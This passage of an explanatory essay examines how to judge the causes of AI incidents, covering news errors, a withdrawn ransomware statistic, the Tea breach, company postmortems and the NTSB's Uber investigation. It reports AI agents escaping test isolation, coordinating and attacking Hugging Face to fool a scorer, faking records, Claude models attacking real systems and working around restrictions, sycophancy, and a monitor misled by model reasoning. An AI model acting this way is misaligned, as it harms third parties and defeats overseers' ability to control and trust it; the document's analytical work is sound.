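Wang and colleagues carried out the second step on a large scale. They gave an AI agent, running on two Claude models, the task of looking past the news coverage of each incident to the most detailed source it could open. If no agent could confirm a source, a person decided what to do with the record. The results for the 253 incidents were as follows:

| Result of the check | Incidents | Share |
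|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| In conflict with the source | 2 | 1% |
| Unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

Even if all seven unconfirmed records were wrong, 96% of the incidents would still have happened roughly as described. Only 29 of the 199 incidents that met the study's conditions for rebuilding relied on news stories alone, and the rest had better sources.

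Most corrections concerned a number, a date or a model name, so more than 1% of these reports may have been wrong about the cause. For example, a checker could correct the hotel's lost bookings from 400 to 340 without learning why the agent cancelled them.

Many reports also don't state a cause, so a checker has nothing to contradict. Wang and colleagues note that reports often describe only what went wrong and seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions or the conversation that led up to the harmful action. Their selection method probably lowered the number of conflicts further, because they collected only events in which an agent took a harmful action. Stories already traced to human error were therefore unlikely to enter the catalogue.

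Measuring how often news stories get causes wrong would require comparing early stories with findings that the reporters could not have seen. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI incidents. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks attention to each over time, which shows what journalists cover but not whether their reports are accurate.

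Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could take 100 incidents that an official body later investigated and have coders record the cause given in every story from the first week, without showing them the official finding. If the stories gave the wrong main cause in 20 incidents, the true rate would probably lie between about 13% and 29%. The result would apply mainly to the kinds of incident that officials investigate, such as vehicle crashes, and less to others, such as a failure in a hotel's booking system.

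### How a wrong cause gets into the news

The Swedish story shows several ways this happens, the first of which is timing. Örn wrote before TV4 had any findings, when the only explanation available came from Aftonbladet's sources. Even before an investigation finishes, an editor can choose between a headline that names a suspected cause and one that describes only the known damage.

Headlines also tend to lose the qualifications that reporters put in the text. TV4's conclusion was public by October 15, and Tom's Hardware included it in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The headline still attributed the deletion to an agent, and the opening sentence stated the deletion by AI as fact, without "reportedly". TV4's attribution of the loss to "the human factor" did not appear until the second paragraph. The reverse happened in Prada (2026), *Did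 AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*. The line under the headline gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup, while the article stated that an AI agent had wiped the season.

The Swedish story may have been easier to accept because it resembled earlier incidents. Prada began with a case in which an agent running on Claude had deleted a company's data, then introduced the Swedish case with "Well, it happened again". Agents had deleted important files several times by then, so another deletion was easy to believe. A plausible pattern is a reason to investigate an explanation, but the explanation still needs evidence from the event itself.

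Corrections may reach fewer people than the original story, or different people. TVBEurope, in Priestley's article, and C21Media, in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*, were the two outlets that led with TV4's denial, and both write for the television industry. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reported the denial only beneath a headline about an AI agent. A handful of stories is too few to tell how far corrections generally spread, but the fourth step calls for a deliberate search because a reader who waits for a correction may never see it.

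### Several reports, one witness

Several reports of an incident are strong evidence for its cause if each reporter found it independently, but often they have not. A database record with many reports attached can therefore look better supported than it is. In March 2026 the MIT AI Incident Tracker counted 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

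Suppose that a reporter's source is wrong about the cause one time in five. If four reporters rely on four unconnected sources, all four will be wrong about once in 600 incidents. If three of them copy the first, all four will be wrong one time in five, the same rate as for a single report. The database counts four reports in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the count which one occurred.

To show how the database links reports to incidents, Russo and colleagues present two articles about the can of bear repellent in Amazon's New Jersey warehouse and describe them as "independent accounts". The first attributes its information to officials and reports that an "automated machine" punctured the can. The second says a robot did it, "according to local news reports". The second article may contain useful details, but it relies on other news reports for what punctured the can and adds no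 new witness.

The nine stories about the Swedish series similarly go back to two sources, Aftonbladet's unnamed informants and TV4. Even the denial that Priestley reported came from an interview with Aftonbladet. To count independent sources, a checker should mark each story whose reporter spoke to someone involved or read a document that the others had not seen. The checker can ignore the unmarked stories when judging the cause. The same applies to entries in the OECD's monitor, where a group of articles can grow through copying alone.

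### The ransomware figure

Sometimes the first source is a research paper that already contains the error. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team came from the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

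The paper's own table shows where that figure came from. It lists eight criminal groups that the researchers classed as users of AI, with the number of attacks by each:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

2,272 is 80.83% of the 2,811 attacks the researchers had on record. They had therefore counted every attack by these eight groups as an AI attack, whether or not anyone had found signs of AI in it. This is the same mistake as blaming one engine's failure on a manufacturing fault because the fault is common in engines of that type. A group may use a language model to write some of its emails and still break into most of its victims' systems with stolen passwords.

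The evidence that the groups used AI at all was also uneven. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, the researchers cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". A forecast for 2025 cannot show what caused attacks in 2023 and 2024. Without Akira, the total falls to 70%. Elsewhere, the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

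The causal claim grew stronger from one version to the next, with no new evidence to support it. In the results, Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to groups that use AI, but in the summary they wrote that AI "drives" the attacks. Five months later, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic was not theoretical.

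Security researchers eventually read the paper itself. Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan then removed the paper from its website and announced that a revised version was coming, Techzine reported.

AI may still have played a part in these attacks, but the withdrawal leaves the share of AI-driven ransomware unknown. The right verdict on the 80% figure is therefore "cannot be determined". Someone who finds the number in an old article can reach that verdict in a few minutes by opening the paper and adding up one column.

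### AI-written code and the Tea breach

Tea is an app on which women warn one another about men they might date. On July 25, 2025, the company discovered that outsiders had got into one of its storage systems and taken about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents. Commentators soon blamed "vibe coding", the practice of having a language model write software and using the result with little review. Digital Watch's *Women-only dating app Tea suffers catastrophic data leak* opened by saying that the leak was "due to unsecured AI-generated code", but later attributed the idea to critics.

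Tea gave a different explanation in its *Update Regarding Cybersecurity Incident*. It said its staff had failed to move some old content to a newer, more secure system, and the intruder reached images stored before February 2024. In *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, the programmer Simon Willison used that date to argue against the AI explanation, because the problem lay in code written before then, when vibe coding was nowhere near good enough to build such a system. Willison shared the general worry about careless use of AI-written code but was confident that this was not to blame here.

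The argument is good, but Willison inferred the age of the code from the dates Tea gave for the images. Somebody could have changed the access settings on the old storage later, although nothing in Tea's statement suggests this. Even if a language model wrote the code, AI was the cause only if a human programmer would probably have locked the storage. Human programmers were leaving storage open to the public long before language models could write software.

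The AI explanation is probably wrong for the images, but it continued to circulate. On August 12, Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) discussed lawsuits over the breach as a possible way to address the use of AI in product development, though it called the AI claim an allegation. Lawyers who want to test liability for AI-written code would be taking a risk with this case, because the code is probably too old for AI to have written it.

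Journalists also corrected Tea, which had at first said it had no evidence that any other user data had been accessed (Fortune, 2025). On July 28, Willison added a note that 404 Media had confirmed a second breach, this time of more than a million private messages, some of them sent that same week. Tea's explanation, that old content had never been moved, could account for the exposure of images from before 2024 but not of messages from July 2025. Willison's argument from dates therefore does not work for the second breach. These accounts do not establish whether AI-written code contributed to the exposure of the messages.

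Tea later confirmed that the intruder had accessed some messages, described this as part of the original incident and took the affected system offline. It put the update at the top of its page but kept the original statement directly below, including the assurance that the breach had affected only users who joined before February 2024.

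## Weighing a company's own postmortem

Tea's first statement understated its breach, even though the company had server logs that no journalist could read. Postmortems, in which an organisation explains a failure of its own system, often have this problem because the organisation that knows the most about what happened also has the most to lose by explaining it.

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies are best placed to explain AI failures because they have the engineers and know how the system operates, but that liability law makes this difficult. Anyone suing over a product has to show harm, and a company's written record of harms and their causes could help them do it. In American lawsuits, plaintiffs can demand such records through a process called discovery. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google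 liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome.

An engineer at the hotel group might write, "We knew in the spring that the tool was cutting records short." That may be the most useful sentence in the file for preventing another accident, but a guest's lawyer would use it against the company in court. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This would probably make products safer, but the public might see the repair without learning the cause.

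McGregor argues from incentives and does not count how many explanations companies withhold. Some companies publish despite the legal risk. OpenAI, for example, explained at length how its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. Liability may therefore affect what a company includes in a postmortem more than whether it writes one.

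### What insiders can do with full records

Engineers at Microsoft have shown what is possible with good records. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models and returns their answers to customers. They had incident tickets, internal postmortems, error logs and performance data, and they could check details with the engineers involved. They sorted the incidents into four categories:

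| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share | Most common problem in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the model | 94 | 60% | Requests timing out |
| Servers and networks | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during the release of changes |

Five engineers each labelled about 31 incidents. When the team labelled a sample of 31 incidents a second time, about 90% of the labels matched, with a kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.70 on root causes when they worked from summaries of public reports. The lists of causes differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but people with logs would plausibly agree more often than people with news stories.

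Even so, the 0.89 measures only how consistently the engineers labelled incidents, and a simple rule probably raised it. When an incident had several causes, they chose whichever appeared first in its summary, even if it was minor. Some labels also describe symptoms rather than causes. A timeout, for example, means that an answer took too long, which could be due to a software fault, an unusually long request or too few processors.

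A better test of a cause is to remove it and see whether the problem stops. In 75 of the 156 incidents, the engineers took no action beyond monitoring, often because the problem cleared up by itself, so there was no repair to test the label against. Ranganathan and colleagues describe one successful repair, in which engineers changed how the service handled long-running requests and the share of one customer's requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month. That is good evidence for the cause, although it comes from a before-and-after comparison for a single customer. Microsoft keeps the underlying records confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the labelling or the test.

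### The attack on Hugging Face

To judge any postmortem, it helps to ask what the company said first, what changed later, what evidence the company showed, who outside the company checked the account, and whether it holds up.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, is an unusually good case because OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside team all published accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those helped break into Hugging Face.

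Hugging Face published first, on July 16, and kept to what it knew. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had got in through a malicious dataset. The company said it did not know which model powered the agent, and it did not guess at a motive.

Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers and did give a motive. OpenAI (2026) wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on solving ExploitGym and had broken in to take the solutions. Hugging Face, which had recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, gave the same motive, presented as an inference, in its detailed timeline of July 29. Schneier on Security reproduces the timeline's summary. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported that the goal was to steal the solutions.

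The two companies' accounts of the motive were not independent, because OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem and alone held the full records of the agents' written reasoning. Their evidence on whether OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack was much closer to independent. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI staff found stolen credentials in files the agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The verdict on OpenAI's involvement is "confirmed".

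The explanation of the agents' motive changed on August 26, when *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the findings of a team from two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for using a forbidden method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

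The right fix depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted the solutions, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by keeping the solutions off Hugging Face. If they already had the flags, that would have achieved little, and removing the impossible tasks that had led them to cheat would have been more useful. Better isolation would have helped in either case.

OpenAI partly accepted the new explanation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, says that most agents already had the correct flag and that the real scorer never checked how they had obtained it, so the attack could not have improved their scores. It still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. This is not false, since some agents did search for solutions, particularly early on. The best verdict on OpenAI's July explanation is "corrected", because the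 agents were trying to cheat but stealing answers was probably not their main aim.

OpenAI's July account was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention any earlier warnings. OpenAI later disclosed that an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, and staff decided that the run did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed on July 4. Staff repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7. Readers of the first account would have concluded that OpenAI needed to fix a software flaw, but the later disclosure also raises the question of who had the authority to stop a test.

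OpenAI supported its fuller account with data. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one they had solved. This fits the explanation that impossible tasks pushed agents into cheating, although agents may also discuss hard tasks more because they spend longer on them. In a more direct test, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

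OpenAI made a third, weaker claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors for its review, so the result may be little evidence of how well they would catch an attack that nobody has studied yet.

The outside investigation was valuable but narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not run the main model involved. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the records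 contained entries that agents had faked. The investigators disclosed all of this, and their finding about the motive is credible partly because OpenAI's account supports it.

OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model, which outsiders would need to judge whether training was a root cause. OpenAI does say that it trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits fit what happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the exact prompt. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions included a claim that an agent would fail if it used any method other than the intended one, so the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer may have come partly from OpenAI.

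### Anthropic's revised account of its evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent for some time. Under McGregor's argument, this is the kind of disclosure we would least expect.

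In all three cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends.

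The report already contained evidence against that explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and in all four it recognised that the company's systems were real but continued the attack.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two causes in the models' behaviour. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

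Anthropic had tested the first explanation, that Claude Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, by returning to points in the original runs, editing the evidence in front of the model and letting it continue. If the explanation was right, stronger signs that the targets were real should have made the model attack less often. They made no meaningful difference to its attack rate, although it acknowledged possible harm more readily, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a single explanation would not have fit both models.

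The misconfiguration was still a real cause, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed. But an incident at the UK AI Security Institute makes it clearer that this was not the only cause. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Some coverage missed the change. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026), a story about the September report, still described the misconfiguration as "the same root cause" behind every case.

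Why the models behaved this way remains unclear. In August, Anthropic suspected that some training tasks had rewarded cheating. It deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, and that model then attacked simulated systems. This shows that such training can cause similar behaviour, but not that it did here. The September analysis of actual training runs found some biased reasoning, but it did not increase as training went on. Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause.

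A fourth incident also turned up in August, because Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a group of records. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. It also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with broad access to records and staff. Those terms are much better than OpenAI's. The July account is rated "corrected" on the facts. Its emphasis on operations was a misattribution, though Anthropic had hedged it and corrected it within two months.

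A company can be candid about the cause of an incident and still judge the harm more leniently than the people affected. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but the Philadelphia police, who had received a false tip from Claude through a site about unsolved murders, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

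### Faults in ordinary products

Most postmortems concern everyday failures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Three days later, OpenAI published a more specific account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It said the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI also admitted that it had no test for flattery before launch and that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. It launched the update anyway because its other tests looked good.

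The second account is better because it includes a decision that somebody could make differently next time. Withdrawing the update was also a limited test, because if the flattery subsided afterwards, something in the update had caused it. But OpenAI withdrew all the changes together, so this doesn't show that the ratings were responsible. OpenAI could have tested that by training one version with the ratings and one without them, keeping everything else the same, but it published no such comparison. No outsider checked the explanation either, so the cause is plausible but unconfirmed.

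Anthropic provided stronger technical evidence in September 2025, after weeks of complaints that Claude's answers had become worse. Some users suspected the company of weakening the model to save money. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic blamed three overlapping bugs. The first sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third made the software choose the wrong next word.

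Anthropic published a short program that reproduced the fault underlying the third bug. Engineers with suitable hardware could run it, which makes it unusually good evidence that the fault existed. Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality because of demand. Outsiders could not check this denial, because confirming the three bugs would not rule out a fourth cause.

Amazon's explanation of an outage at AWS, its cloud computing business, is harder to judge. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption the previous December had involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and its solution was to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with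 any developer tool or a manual change.

Both explanations could be true. If the engineer's access had been narrower, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. If a person had been making the changes, the environment might have survived, because an engineer asked to fix a small problem would probably not start by deleting everything. Amazon has shown that a person could have caused the same outage, but to rule out AI as a cause, it would have to show that a person probably would have. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible response to either cause. Without the logs and the engineer's instructions to Kiro, outsiders cannot determine whether AI was a cause, and a headline that blamed only Kiro would be no better supported than Amazon's denial.

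### Explanations that outsiders had to correct

Two older cases show what can happen when a company doesn't correct a flawed account of an incident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's early public statements described the first collision but left out the dragging.

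Those statements correctly blamed the other driver for the start of the crash, but the other driver's actions could not explain why the taxi moved again. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in the month of the crash. In 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A reader could have checked every sentence in the early statements, found no errors, and still missed the part of the crash that Cruise's software caused.

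A company can leave an unsupported cause in its postmortem for months, as Microsoft did after a breach that didn't involve AI. In 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of US officials. Microsoft wrote that September that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, found that Microsoft had no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft told the board in November that its post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. How the hackers obtained the key remained unknown. During those four months or so, security teams elsewhere could have been checking their own crash dumps because of an explanation Microsoft had already told the board was inaccurate.

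### Signs of a strong postmortem

The best sign that a postmortem is accurate is a test that could have proved the company wrong. Anthropic's edited reruns were such a test, and they proved its first explanation wrong. Its 2025 bug program was another, because the program would have run correctly if the fault had not existed. Length is a less reliable sign. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident is 37 pages long but omits the prompt.

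A strong postmortem also separates what the records show from interpretation. Statements about motive need particular care because a log can show that an agent copied a file, but the reason usually comes from the agent's own written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic found that such reasoning can mislead software as well as people. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

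A useful postmortem dates the decisions it describes and names the teams or roles that made them. OpenAI's late May sighting and its June 27 alert help another laboratory more than a general admission that monitoring was inadequate, because they show where someone could have intervened. If every cause listed in a postmortem is a software fault, the company probably ended its investigation too early.

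It also helps to ask whether the company benefits from blaming the cause it names, because even an admission that seems candid can be convenient. "User error" is embarrassing for Amazon's engineers but good for sales of Kiro, and a misconfigured test is less alarming to Anthropic's customers than a reckless model. These benefits do not make either explanation false, but they are a reason to want better evidence for the part that clears the product.

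Corrections count in a company's favour if they are prompt and easy to find. In its September report, Anthropic quoted and withdrew its earlier claim, so readers could see what had changed. Tea left its old assurance on the same page as the update that contradicted it, and Microsoft waited months to correct its account. If a postmortem has never been changed, it may be right, or nobody may have rechecked it.

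Outside review adds most when the reviewers choose the questions, see the original records and can publish without the company's approval. Few reviews meet all three conditions. Wijk and colleagues saw original records but had little control over the scope, so their work is good evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face and almost none about how OpenAI's training produced that behavior. CrowdStrike, a security company, also checked OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist OpenAI's lawyers. A claim such as "external experts validated our findings" deserves less weight if those experts have published nothing themselves.

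## Comparing first accounts with official investigations

Official investigators usually have the access and independence that most outside reviewers of AI companies lack. Their findings are therefore the best available check on the first public accounts, although trained investigators also disagree about causes.

### What legal powers add

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, can subpoena records and witnesses, question people under oath, and inspect vehicles. Reporters can ask for the same material, but companies can refuse, and database editors depend largely on what reporters publish. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how investigative boards in transport identify root causes that then inform safety measures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose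 AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes incident investigation in AI as still immature.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how investigators with access to electronic records can check claims that an interview alone could not verify. An Uber test car had killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The employee supervising the car told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's control tablet. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the tablet's log showed that nobody had touched it for the last 19 minutes.

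The investigators also examined the car's brakes and tires, had a laboratory test the victim's blood, and returned to the road at night to see how dark it was. They put their supporting evidence in a public file so others could check their reasoning.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This eases the problem that McGregor describes, in which a company's honest explanation becomes evidence against it. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both produce safety lessons and hold companies to account, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. But a no-blame investigation still depends partly on those it investigates. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department took part in the Tempe inquiry, and Uber supplied most of the data about its own software.

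### Three explanations for a death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber car was driving itself when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that a computer or a human driver would have had difficulty avoiding her because she "came from the shadows right into the roadway". *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) repeated Moir's account and the statement by the car's human supervisor that the collision had come "like a flash".

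Tempe Police Chief Moir qualified her first account, telling the San Francisco Chronicle what she suspected "preliminarily". But Techdirt's *Tempe Police Chief Indicates The Uber Self-Driving Car Probably Isn't At Fault* (2018) already predicted that the hand-wringing over self-driving cars would look silly. A day later, Moir called the crash "unavoidable" in a second interview, without the qualification, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

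After the victim was blamed, two other explanations followed within about three months, one blaming the software and the other the supervisor. In May, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report that the software had detected Herzberg but decided it "didn't need to react right away". In June, Moir's own department called the crash "entirely avoidable". In a 300-page report, the department concluded that the crash would not have happened if the supervisor had not been distracted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed 'The Voice' just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

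Moir had relied on video from the car, which made the road look much darker than it was. When police drove the same car slowly towards the site at the same hour, an officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. Streetlights lit Herzberg's path, and the NTSB found nothing blocking the supervisor's view during the last 5.6 seconds. The speeds in the first story were also wrong. Jenkins put the car at 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, but according to the official report, the car approached at about 45 mph, the speed limit.

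### What the software did in 5.6 seconds

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what the software took her for and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
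| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed her label, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It then treated a person who had been crossing steadily for several seconds as a new object, which it usually assumed was standing still. If a label lasted, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane as traffic does. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The software was also not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road except at a crosswalk, although Uber trained its supervisors to expect people to cross elsewhere.

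The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid hard stops for false alarms. The supervisor was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. When the second ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard because Uber allowed hard braking only if that would prevent a collision altogether, not to make one less severe. The supervisor took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

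Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her, even though it seems like the obvious cause. When the delay began, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Without the delay, the software would have given the same alert and gentle slowdown a second earlier. Discarding the tracking history mattered more because it used up the time in which ordinary braking would have worked.

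Several other changes would probably have prevented the death:

- Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its system was driving, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of Herzberg's movements. In the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.
- Uber's revised software, in a simulation of the same crash, identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time.
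- An attentive supervisor would have had roughly two to four seconds in which to see her and begin to react.

Volvo and Uber were testing their own products, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. Track tests by an outside laboratory, Thatcham Research, supported Volvo's result. A standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's simulation is less useful for identifying any single fault because the company had changed several parts of the software at once.

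### One probable cause and several others

In November 2019 the NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and again from about six seconds to one second before the impact.

The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its supervisors and lack of measures against complacency. The test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. Managers rarely looked at recordings from the cameras facing the supervisors, but found violations when they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 supervisors breaking its phone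 rules and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's light oversight of testing.

Each of the three early explanations identified part of the cause but omitted Uber's role. Even the police report, which was right about the supervisor's phone use, gave little basis for any remedy beyond replacing the supervisor. The NTSB addressed all its recommendations to organisations: Uber, the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, and the association of state vehicle authorities.

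The NTSB's choice of the supervisor's inattention as *the* probable cause is open to dispute. The same report explains that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures, and it calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts this analysis. The two are compatible, since her distraction can be both a typical effect of the job and a cause of the death. But the critic has a point about the ranking, because nothing in the simulations or the sight tests shows that her inattention was more of a cause than Uber's decision to rely on one unmonitored person.

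Prosecutors and courts were deciding criminal liability, not identifying root causes. Meyer (2019), in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*, reported that the criminal case against the company had ended, eight months before the NTSB published its criticism. The supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). A reader who took those outcomes as findings about cause would conclude that Uber's safety management played no part in the crash.

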